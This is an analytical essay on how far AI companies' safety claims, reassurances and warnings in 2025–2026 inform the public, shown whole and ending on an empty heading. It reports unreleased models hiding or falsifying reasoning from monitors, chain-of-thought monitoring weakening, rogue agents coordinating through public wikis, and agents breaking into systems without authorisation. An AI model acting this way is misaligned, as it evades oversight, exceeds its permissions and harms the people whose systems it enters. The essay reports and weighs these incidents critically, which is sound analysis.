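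An average can hide a particular fault here too. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal and dangerous even when nobody gets hurt. Still, a person who believed Waymo's figures would be closer to the truth than one who ignored them. About six in ten American drivers told the motoring organisation AAA in early 2025 that they were afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Some may have had reasons other than safety, but those who thought the cars crashed more often than human drivers do were wrong about Waymo.

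Believing Waymo's safety claims also does little damage if they are somewhat wrong, because its passengers aren't responsible for steering or watching the road. Tesla's drivers, by contrast, are the main safeguard against their cars' mistakes, so exaggerating what the car can do weakens that safeguard.

### ChatGPT and the word "mitigated"

In 2025 there were repeated reports of people becoming delusional or suicidal during long conversations with ChatGPT. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. According to PolitiFact, they said the chatbot had acted as a "suicide coach".

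On 14 October Sam Altman announced in a post that OpenAI would relax ChatGPT's restrictions. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI* gives the reasoning. OpenAI had made the chatbot restrictive because of mental health concerns, which had made it less enjoyable for many people without such problems, and the company had now "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues". Altman also mentioned new tools, but the post included no data. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) reports that adults who verified their age would be able to get erotica.

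Thirteen days later, OpenAI published estimates of how many users show certain signs in a given week. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports these estimates, and the last column of the table applies them to 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in conversations with ChatGPT | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
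| Suicidal intent or planning | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Both columns are accurate but give very different impressions, so a company that wants to calm people will prefer the percentages and a campaigner will prefer the totals. Neither column shows how many people ChatGPT harmed. About one American adult in 20 seriously considers suicide in any year, so a service with 800 million users will have many who are suicidal even if it makes none of them worse, and it may help some of them.

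OpenAI also reported that, in tests on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its updated model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI picked these conversations because they were hard, so the model should fail less often in ordinary use. But the company also wrote the test and decided what counted as a pass.

Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University notes that Steven Adler, who led safety research at OpenAI until late 2024, responded in the New York Times the day after the figures came out. Adler wanted the company to prove its claim. OpenAI had published the October figures without any from earlier months, so readers could not tell whether the problem had shrunk. Adler suggested that OpenAI publish such numbers regularly, so that people could see the trend and notice if the company stopped publishing them.

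Altman described serious problems as affecting a very small percentage of users in fragile states. Mental health professionals told the New York Times that this might understate the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. In November, a Times investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Seven more parties sued OpenAI the same month.

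These revelations show how serious the problem had been, but they don't prove that Altman was wrong in October. Raine died in April 2025, and most of the other cases that came to light that autumn also began with older versions of ChatGPT, so they can't show whether the repair worked. The Times investigation was fairly favourable about the repair. Outside experts agreed that the newer model, GPT-5, was safer than the one it replaced, though it could still miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

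"Mitigate" was probably accurate in its dictionary sense of "make less severe," but many people would have taken it to mean that OpenAI had solved the problem. Nothing the company published that month supported that reading. The difference mattered because Altman cited the improvement as the reason for removing protections. If a fix prevents 60% of failures and the company then allows longer and more intimate conversations, total harm could fall or rise, and only regularly reported figures would show which.

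### How much water a prompt uses

Some frightening figures about AI are much too high. In 2024 the Washington Post and researchers at the University of California, Riverside, estimated that writing a 100-word email with GPT-4 used 519 millilitres of water, slightly more than a bottle, and 0.14 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The "bottle of water per email" figure spread widely.

In August 2025 Google published measurements from its own data centres. The median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. Google described its findings as "substantially lower than many public estimates," according to Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025).

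The email estimate for water is about 2,000 times Google's figure for a prompt. This gap has two parts.

519 mL ÷ 0.26 mL ≈ 583 (more electricity) × 3.4 (more water per unit of electricity)

The second part exists largely because the Post's figure included water that power stations use. AI Singapore's *Is Google’s Reveal of Gemini’s Impact Progress or Greenwashing?* (2025) criticises Google for leaving that water out, contrary to standard practice. The criticism is fair, but including the water would raise five drops to perhaps twenty, still far less than a bottle. Nearly all of the gap comes from the electricity. An email is longer than many answers and GPT-4 was an older, less efficient model, but these differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 583.

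Google could have published even lower figures. According to Google Cloud, counting only the specialised chips that do the calculations would have given 0.10 watt-hours of electricity and 0.12 millilitres of water. The company also counted idle machines, ordinary processors and the running of the building. Mytton reports in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that the specialised chips accounted for only 58% of the electricity.

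The larger number makes Google's account more credible than Altman's statement earlier that summer that an average ChatGPT query uses about a fifteenth of a teaspoon of water. Altman's figure, 0.33 millilitres, is close to Google's and may well be right, but United Nations University points out that OpenAI did not disclose how it calculated the figure. Google did not release its underlying data either. Mistral, a French developer, reported 50 millilitres for a page of text, nearly 200 times Google's figure per prompt, but the two numbers measure different things. Mistral's comes from a life cycle assessment, which counts more than the water that cools a data centre.

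Half of all prompts use more than the median, and some may use hundreds of times more. Mytton notes that Google did not precisely define a prompt. The figure covers only text, so it excludes images and video, as well as the training of the models. The median text prompt of May 2025 also doesn't represent an agent that works for three hours on one instruction.

A figure per prompt can't show AI's total electricity use. ChatGPT's users sent about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. At 0.24 watt-hours each, these would take about 0.22 terawatt-hours a year. United Nations University's *AI's Environmental Cost, Made Visible* cites an International Energy Agency projection that the world's data centres will use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than Japan's total electricity use. Not all of that is for AI, but it is over 4,000 times what the prompts would need, so it can't be estimated by counting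 chatbot prompts. Google reported that the electricity used per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, but total use still rises if the amount of work grows faster than that.

Google's message therefore gave more accurate beliefs to people who felt guilty about asking a chatbot for a recipe. But it would mislead residents of a dry county if they used it to judge whether a new data centre would strain their water supply. For that, they need to know how much water the data centre will take in August, and from where.

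### Two encryption stories in one week

Encryption keeps bank payments and private messages secret with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A large enough quantum computer could solve the problems behind much of today's encryption, though none yet exists. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore published replacements. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

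For two weeks in November 2026, rumours spread that an AI had secretly broken encryption. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that some people falsely claimed on social media that it had broken RSA, one of the most widely used systems. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on what its unreleased Claude model had actually found. One described a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice problems that ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on. The other three supported the security of lattice encryption. Anthropic released computer-checked proofs with them and acknowledged that the attack would need a prohibitive amount of computing power.

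It had also shown the results two weeks earlier to outside cryptographers, who formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) and published their own verdict the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why an important discovery could leave the standards standing. The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, which means that its cost grows far more slowly than an exponential as the problem gets bigger. For a simple version of the problem of size n, the number of steps is roughly

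n^(c × log₂ n)

where c is a fixed number. The standards use n = 256, and log₂ 256 is 8. If c were 1, the attack would take 256⁸ steps, or 2⁶⁴, which is within reach of a large organisation with ordinary computers. If c were 16, it would take 2¹⁰²⁴, which no computer could ever finish. The growth rate alone doesn't reveal which is the case, so the panel estimated the actual cost. It came out far above 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even for the weakest versions of the standards, vastly more than the best attacks already known.

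The panel also noted that the new attack gains most as blocks grow, while ML-KEM and ML-DSA get stronger by adding more blocks of size 256, not by using larger blocks. But it expected researchers to improve the attack soon and did not know whether the improvements would ever threaten the standards. It advised organisations to choose the highest security level they can support, to combine systems based on different mathematics, and to make each one easy to replace.

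The panel also recommended continuing the move to the new standards, because delay means relying for longer on older systems, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. Someone who heard only that AI had found an attack on the new standards might have decided to wait. The same estimate supported both the panel's reassurance about the standards and its urgency about the transition.

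Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that put existing systems at risk, according to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026). The agency called for the move to newer encryption to speed up immediately, because adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. It did not name the companies or the algorithms.

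On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, affected algorithms currently in use, and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's published research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The same day NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its new standards, but told organisations to speed up their transition aggressively. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said jointly that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in systems that protect sensitive data (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026, *Encryption warning*, relaying the BBC).

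The calming message of 30 November from Anthropic and the panel was accurate about the lattice results, and nothing since has contradicted it. But many people had been asking whether AI had found a way to break encryption, and a reader who took "not a threat" as the answer to that broader question would have been wrong within two days. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic knew about the other discovery when it published. If it did, it had a good reason to keep quiet, since describing a weakness before anyone can fix it helps attackers.

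American agencies also said that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, according to EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). This reassurance deserves less weight than the panel's verdict because outsiders can rework the panel's estimate but can't examine a secret discovery. The agencies' wording also does not rule out a threat that is narrow or a few years away.

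Anthropic handled an earlier result more simply. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, a very common cipher. Anthropic said that neither attack affected any system in use, and published enough detail for others to check.

### What staff fear and what the public hears

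Outsiders can count crashes and measure water use, but they can't test an unreleased model, so they depend on what the company's staff and executives say about it.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Axios that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or falsified it for the people monitoring them. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

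Both companies responded, and neither denied the problem. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Its spokesperson added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

That last remark suggests that even an unreleased model can hurt people, though many readers might have assumed, reassuringly, that it couldn't. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face. The companies also use these models for their own work, so the public can be exposed to them without seeing them.

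The companies' leaders made alarming public statements during the same months. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and Altman promoted the proposal as the most important thing the company had published in a while. In September Anthropic's head of alignment, quoting an essay by Dario Amodei, wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", and the company repeated the warning when it listed its shares on Nasdaq. The tobacco companies, by contrast, publicly denied what their scientists privately accepted.

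Researchers and investors heard that safety was falling behind, but people who bought an agent from OpenAI that autumn saw a cartoon character in a bow tie and heard that its model was much better aligned than the one the company had cancelled. Both messages can be true, because the warnings mainly concern models more powerful than the ones on sale. A customer would still want to know that the people building the next version of the product doubt they can control it.

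The Axios report is limited as evidence because its sources were anonymous and frightened employees are more likely than contented ones to call a reporter. If one worried employee in ten spoke to Axios and nobody else did, two dozen sources would mean about 240 worried people in companies that employ thousands. "Many" could mean a small minority or a majority. The report shows that serious doubts exist inside both companies and that some staff are more worried than their executives, but not how far the typical engineer's estimate of the risk is from the chief executive's public one.

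### The cases side by side

| Message | Evidence offered with it | What the company knew, or what came out later | Someone who believed it moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla: the name "Autopilot" | Crash figures that mixed different kinds of road | Drivers had to supervise; regulators and a jury found fault | Away from the actual risk |
| Cruise: humans are terrible drivers | Collision figures from a small fleet | Cruise filed a false report about a serious injury | Closer on ordinary collisions, away on the company's honesty |
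| Waymo: 82% fewer injury crashes | Counts, methods and data | A recall over school buses | Closer |
| OpenAI: serious mental health issues "mitigated" | None at first, then figures for one month | Earlier harm was worse than many knew; newer models were safer | Closer if they heard "reduced", away if they heard "solved" |
| Google: five drops of water per prompt | A detailed method but no raw data | Water at power stations and total use left out | Closer on a single prompt, no nearer on data centres |
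| Anthropic and the panel: lattice standards still stand | Proofs and a cost estimate | A separate weakness in systems already in use | Closer on the standards, away if they applied it to all encryption |
| OpenAI and Anthropic: we may slow down or hold back | One example of a delay from Anthropic | Staff doubt that anyone can control the internal models | Unclear |

The messages that held up best gave a number and explained the calculation. This also made them easier to attack. Critics could fault Google for leaving out power stations or Waymo for counting empty cars, and readers could then estimate how much each flaw mattered. Nobody can make such an estimate for a name or the word "mitigated". Seven messages are too few to show how often AI companies mislead people, particularly since several became well known because of a lawsuit or scandal.

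Even the accurate statements covered less than people had asked about. Google measured the water used by a single prompt, while residents were asking about a reservoir. When people asked whether AI could break encryption, cryptographers had assessed only one attack. The speakers mostly stated these limits, but headlines tend to omit them.

An exaggerated message also does more damage when it leads people to drop a precaution. A person who wrongly believes that a prompt uses five drops of water instead of twenty isn't harmed. But the name of Tesla's driver-assistance system could lead drivers to take their eyes off the road, and OpenAI cited an unproven improvement as a reason to loosen ChatGPT's restrictions.

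## Whether the companies' own warnings cause the fear

AI companies pay for advertisements to calm people, while their leaders tell the same people that AI might kill them. If those warnings frightened the public, the companies could reduce fear without spending anything by speaking more carefully. After a violent crime, people in and around the industry began arguing about whether the warnings were to blame, and they continued for much of 2026.

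### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At 3:45 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. It bounced off the house and nobody was hurt, according to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*. A criminal complaint alleges that a 20-year-old man threw it, then drove to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to kill everyone inside. The authorities found a manifesto in which the man warned that AI would make humanity extinct.

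Altman wrote in a blog post that afternoon that people's fear of AI was justified because the technology would bring perhaps the largest change society has ever seen. But he also predicted an "unbelievably good" future and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric" (Fortune, 2026).

*OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* (Angelo, 2026) quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, as saying that some of the talk about AI "is not necessarily responsible" and has consequences. Lehane criticised the optimists who promise everyone a beach house and the "doomers" who expect disaster, and pointed out that the extreme predictions had not come true. He wanted companies to explain why AI would be good for people and their families.

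There is a good case for this view, because a warning from someone who builds AI is more frightening than the same warning from a stranger, and most listeners cannot check it. Some of the predictions also looked weak at the time. Amodei had warned in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, had predicted that it would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. Angelo cites a February survey of 6,000 executives, the vast majority of whom had seen little effect on their operations, and notes that American employers added 178,000 jobs in March. But these figures are only relevant to predictions about work, and one year is too short to show that a forecast of catastrophe within ten years was wrong.

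The attack is weak evidence about the effect of anyone's words. The manifesto suggests that its writer feared extinction, but it doesn't show who persuaded him. Altman linked the attack to a critical magazine profile. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, condemned the crime the same day in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). Even an accurate warning can inspire a crime, which is a good reason to word warnings carefully but not evidence about whether the hazard is real.

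In Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, Casey Newton replied to Altman that the public had begun to believe AI leaders' own warnings. Altman had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Recent models also supported these warnings, since Anthropic's Mythos had just proved able to find unknown weaknesses in decades-old software.

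Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, also noticed that Altman was recommending the democratic process while OpenAI lobbied against several attempts to regulate it. The company had worked to weaken the European Union's AI Act. It also backed an Illinois bill that would protect it from liability for serious harm if it published safety reports and did not cause the harm recklessly or intentionally.

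Newton is right about who raised the alarm, and it is hard to see how Altman could call the fear justified and also want much less talk of it. Mythos's ability to find software flaws confirms the warnings about hacking, but it is only modest evidence for the warnings about extinction.

### Amodei's answer and Anthropic's advertisement

In an August post that Willison quotes, Amodei agreed that the public's negative view of AI is a big problem, but denied that warnings about risks from him and other leaders were the main cause. In his view, ordinary people have distrusted companies, governments and the technology industry for decades, and suspect that AI is the latest way to take advantage of them. He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised, which he said a "glitzy marketing campaign" would not fix.

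Amodei has an obvious interest in this diagnosis, since he warns about AI more than almost anyone. The part about distrust fits the polls well, because Americans have as little confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI as in the companies that build it. The part about benefits fits less well, because far more people say that chatbots help their productivity than say they hurt it, and young adults, who are especially likely to use AI, have become more worried each year since 2024.

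Lehane's position was closer to Amodei's than the April quotations suggest. In a May interview, reported in Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026), he said that bad politics could crush the AI companies unless they found ways to share the wealth they create, as Alaska shares its oil revenue with residents. He apparently thought the problem went beyond tone.

Anthropic advertised on television without a positive spin. Its commercial "There's hope in hard questions" opens on a burning house, then shows facial recognition software scanning a crowd, a person asleep on a city street and rows of tombstones, while voices ask questions such as "Can AI be trusted?" *There's hope in hard questions*, the campaign's web page, says the company travelled across the United States to record people's concerns and hopes. One participant, a substitute teacher named Kamille, waited six years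 for the diagnosis of a chronic illness and wonders whether AI could make diagnosis quicker.

Altman, who runs Anthropic's main competitor, wrote that he had thought the commercial was satire. According to TechRadar's *I thought it was satire*, viewers' comments ranged from "dystopian marketing slop" to "the greatest commercial I've ever seen". Gioino believes that the commercial made the whole industry, including Anthropic, look as if it were creating a dystopia. She compares it to telling people not to think of an elephant, which makes them picture one, and recommends following the example of airlines, which keep the word "safety" out of their advertisements.

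That may be sound advice for selling tickets, but Gioino did not measure what viewers believed before and after the commercial, and people who comment on a video are not a fair sample of those who watched it. The commercial is also weak as a warning, because any developer could film tombstones and ask whether AI can be trusted, however safe or dangerous its models were. Viewers should therefore learn as little about the risk from the burning house as from a cheerful Dot in a bow tie, even if the house frightens them.

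### Do warnings sell AI?

By September the warnings had become louder, and more people suspected that they served the companies' interests. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, says OpenAI and Anthropic stood to gain because both were preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to influence the rules for their technology before the midterm elections. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that everyone was again discussing extinction while existing dangers, such as military AI, got less attention. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had been asking for regulation for years, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to that company's pause in training.

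Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, considers it pointless to guess what the executives believe and argues that, whatever they believe, talk of extinction let them avoid questions about data centres and AI in schools just as opposition to both was growing. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement, because people who think AI could end civilisation will assume it can also handle routine tasks such as email.

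There is some evidence against the idea that alarm is good marketing. In April, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and restriction, and that OpenAI's positive message would win. Lennard concedes that AI stocks fell during the September warnings, and The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that alarm from Anthropic could complicate the company's share offering. But stock prices move for many reasons, and some business customers may well see talk of catastrophic risk as a sign of diligence. Dresser's memo also shows that calls for a more positive tone can have a commercial motive, just as warnings can.

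A warning is weaker evidence when it benefits whoever gives it, and the likelihood test shows roughly how much weaker. In the earlier example, a company announced a serious fault in 30 of 100 dangerous systems and only 9 of 900 safe ones, so an announcement raised the chance of danger from 10% to 77%. Suppose alarm attracts investors, so the company warns about 60 of the dangerous systems and 270 of the safe ones. A warning would then raise the chance of danger from 10% to only about 18%.

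chance of danger after a warning = 60 ÷ (60 + 270) ≈ 18%

The warning still ought to worry people a little, but nothing like as much.

How well a warning advertises the product depends on its content. Claiming that a model is powerful enough to threaten humanity flatters the engineers who built it. But a company doesn't make its product more appealing by admitting that its model broke into another company's computers and that its monitoring is getting worse, because a business about to connect an agent to its accounts wants one that stays within its limits. Warnings about power therefore deserve heavy skepticism, while admissions of lost control are still close to statements against the company's own interest.

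Serazio adds that doomsday talk is part of the sales pitch whether or not the speaker intends it. But this version of the argument is no reason to disbelieve a warning. If a researcher would have given the same warning without any benefit to the company, the benefit doesn't make it less informative.

The suspicion about regulation has some basis. In a policy post, OpenAI cited its chief scientist's September essay as a reason for lawmakers to move faster. But someone who truly thought AI was dangerous would also ask for rules, so the request alone is weak evidence of motive. Whether the company supports rules that would burden it is better evidence, and on this the Illinois liability bill counts against OpenAI.

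### What three autumn warnings cost their authors

In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. The essay was most specific about chain-of-thought monitoring, in which researchers read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI had relied heavily on this method, and Pachocki gave three reasons why it was becoming less dependable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which the company has to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it down. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

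There is no sign that the essay hurt Pachocki. He published it on OpenAI's own website, and The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, notes that Altman shared it approvingly. On the same day, OpenAI reported in another post that its research agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a human worked. Pachocki also wrote in the essay that GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale for three days, was significantly better aligned than the model before it. The essay could still hurt the company, since customers now know from OpenAI itself that its main way of checking on its models is getting weaker. For that reason, the passage on monitoring is better evidence than the talk of an alien mind.

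Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a post on X that people viewed more than 115 million times. Coxon wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade is out, and that this was "not a marketing stunt." He had worked at Anthropic for four months, and employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation (*Scoop*, 2026). He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but his post accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, which was unlikely to raise the value of those shares.

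Coxon gave up his job and the shares that came with it, which is strong evidence that he meant what he wrote but much weaker evidence that he is right, since sincere people can be wrong about the future. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that it would have to if the race continued. Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal from his resignation about what some insiders fear, but little about any particular failure. An engineer who resigned over a specific test result would give them more to check.

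The third warning came on 30 November, when Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that the leading labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and that each lab show it has adequate safeguards before its AI passes a limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their reasoning that an AI vastly beyond human understanding may be beyond human control even if it is perfectly aligned. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

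Altman and Brockman have so far given up nothing by proposing limits. The limits depend on an agreement among rivals that does not yet exist, and in the same text they called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. A company would have good reason to propose a speed limit for everyone if it expected to lose the race or if it was really frightened. The proposal would become much better evidence of their fear if OpenAI held back a profitable model because of it while a competitor went ahead. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra two months earlier is more persuasive than the proposal because the company gave up a planned product.

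### Does concern rise after warnings?

If warnings cause the fear, concern should rise when warnings become more frequent. Musk compared building AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014 and Altman wrote about the end of humanity in 2015, but fewer than four in ten Americans told Pew in 2021 and 2022 that they were more concerned than excited about AI. The hope of selling shares in 2026 also can't explain warnings made more than a decade earlier.

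Concern then jumped in the months after ChatGPT's release. In those months, an open letter called for a pause in AI development, and Altman and Amodei signed the statement on extinction. The jump fits both explanations, since millions of people were trying the technology while its makers were calling it dangerous.

The following three years are more informative. The warnings continued, and in January 2026 Amodei wrote that humanity "needs to wake up." Yet overall concern in June 2026 was the same as in 2023. This counts against the idea that each new warning frightens more people, though Pew's question can't detect growing fear among people who were already more concerned than excited. The warnings may also have kept concern from falling as people got used to chatbots.

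Adults under 30 are the exception, and their growing concern could come partly from the predictions about entry-level jobs. But young people looking for work can also see for themselves whether employers are hiring, and the polls don't separate these influences.

The best evidence that warnings can matter comes from September 2026. Franzen (2026) cites a Blue Rose Research poll of about 2,300 responses, dated 9 September, in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. In the poll, 64% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to endanger human survival one day, and 80% thought a great many jobs would disappear within five to ten years. The Bloomberg journalist Joe Weisenthal said attitudes had shifted by a year's worth in one week.

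Blue Rose is aligned with the Democratic Party, and a technology think tank has criticised its AI polling for leading questions. Leading questions can exaggerate the level of concern, but they distort week-to-week changes less if the wording stays the same. The timing is a more serious problem, because the public was reacting to both warnings and events that week. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the next day Willison wrote about rogue OpenAI agents that had communicated through public wikis. Pachocki's essay followed on the 6th and Coxon's resignation on the 8th, one day before the date on the poll. Amodei called for a slower pace only afterwards. A single week of data also cannot show whether the change lasted.

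### Experiments on alarming messages

Experiments can separate the effect of warnings on public fear from the effect of events. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, warnings of catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their worry about present harms.

This is a problem for the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public. Lennard and Shoker could reply that they worry about the attention of journalists and lawmakers, who have limited space and time. A senator who spends a hearing on superintelligence can't spend it on wastewater from data centres, and an experiment with ordinary readers doesn't measure this competition for attention.

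Reading a warning once in an online survey is also limited exposure. The Harvard event on existential risk offered more, with a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 60% of the attendees who had known little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it. There was no comparison group, but the pattern suggests that warnings most affect people who have not heard them before, which might be why concern levelled off after 2023.

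Engagious's dial tests compared warnings with events more directly, though they were small and not randomised. The story of a real AI break-in seemed to alarm participants more than quotations from executives did. If that holds more widely, the public would stay frightened even if executives stopped giving warnings, as long as their companies' agents kept carrying out break-ins. A better experiment would give randomly chosen people the same warning from a chief executive, from a researcher who had just resigned and from a professor, with and without an account of a real incident.

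### What calmer language would change

Toning down the warnings would probably not calm the public much, since concern has barely risen or fallen with them since 2023. How well people's concern would then match the actual risk depends on what the companies leave out.

Some alarming messages could be dropped without leaving anyone less informed about AI. In *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, Cal Newport mentions that Altman posted a picture of the Death Star from *Star Wars* around the release of GPT-5. Personal estimates are a harder case. When Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, he told people something true about his own beliefs, but a listener who took it for the field's consensus would be badly misled. Calmer language could improve calibration here, as long as it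 kept the number and added the range of expert opinion.

By contrast, Pachocki's three reasons for trusting monitoring less are specific, can be tested by other researchers, and concern a product that people use. The American public already thinks a deadly or very costly AI disaster is much less likely than experts do, so leaving out such admissions would push many people further from the best available estimate. Lehane's advice to emphasise what AI will do for families does not distinguish between the Death Star and the monitoring problem, and a communications department that followed it would find the monitoring problem more embarrassing.

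A company that stopped announcing bad news would also make its silence less reassuring. In the example with 1,000 systems, the company that announces grave faults says nothing about 961 of them, of which 70 are dangerous, so customers who hear nothing about a system can lower their estimate of the chance that it is dangerous from 10% to 7.3%. If the company adopted a policy of never alarming anyone, that estimate would go back to 10%. Customers would also have no way to tell which 39 systems it would otherwise have warned them about.

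## Ways to make a company's reassurance checkable

A company that can hide its faults controls how much people can infer from its silence. Laws, outside examiners and employees can reduce that control and make it riskier for the company to call a dangerous system safe. If the company makes fewer false claims of safety as a result, each claim it does make is stronger evidence that the system is safe.

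### California's ban on false statements

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) forbids developers of the most advanced AI models to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from those models, or about how they manage that risk. It applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead people about whether they follow it.

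The ban doesn't apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believes a model is safe, but has ignored test results that suggest otherwise, would meet the first condition and probably fail the second. Lawmakers added this exception late, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, and at the same stage they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty.

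A fine deters a false statement only if the company expects to lose more than it gains.

expected fine = chance of being caught × size of the fine

If the state caught one false statement in four, the expected fine would be at most $250,000, which is very little for a company that takes in more than $500 million a year. Lawsuits and lost customers could cost the company much more.

The ban is also narrow. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without human oversight, or escapes control. Of the seven messages about AI compared earlier, the ban clearly covers only what OpenAI and Anthropic have told the public about their hard-to-control internal models. It does not cover a chatbot that harms vulnerable people one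 at a time or a data centre that drains a reservoir. Within its scope, the ban applies to alarm as well as reassurance, so a developer that invented a catastrophic danger to impress investors would also break the law.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model, which gives the public some evidence to check their statements against. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, but the public can't see these summaries. All developers under the law must tell the office about a critical safety incident within 15 days. From 2027 the office will publish annual reports on such incidents, but customers won't be able to use them to check one company's claims because, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the information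 will be anonymised and aggregated.

Many revealing incidents don't count as critical. For example, when OpenAI's agents entered government websites without authorisation, the company would probably have had to report it only if someone had been injured, or if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

In the first well-known complaint, in February 2026, a watchdog group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the framework required them only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. A company that writes its own framework can limit its legal exposure by wording it loosely.

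### New York, consumer law and share offerings

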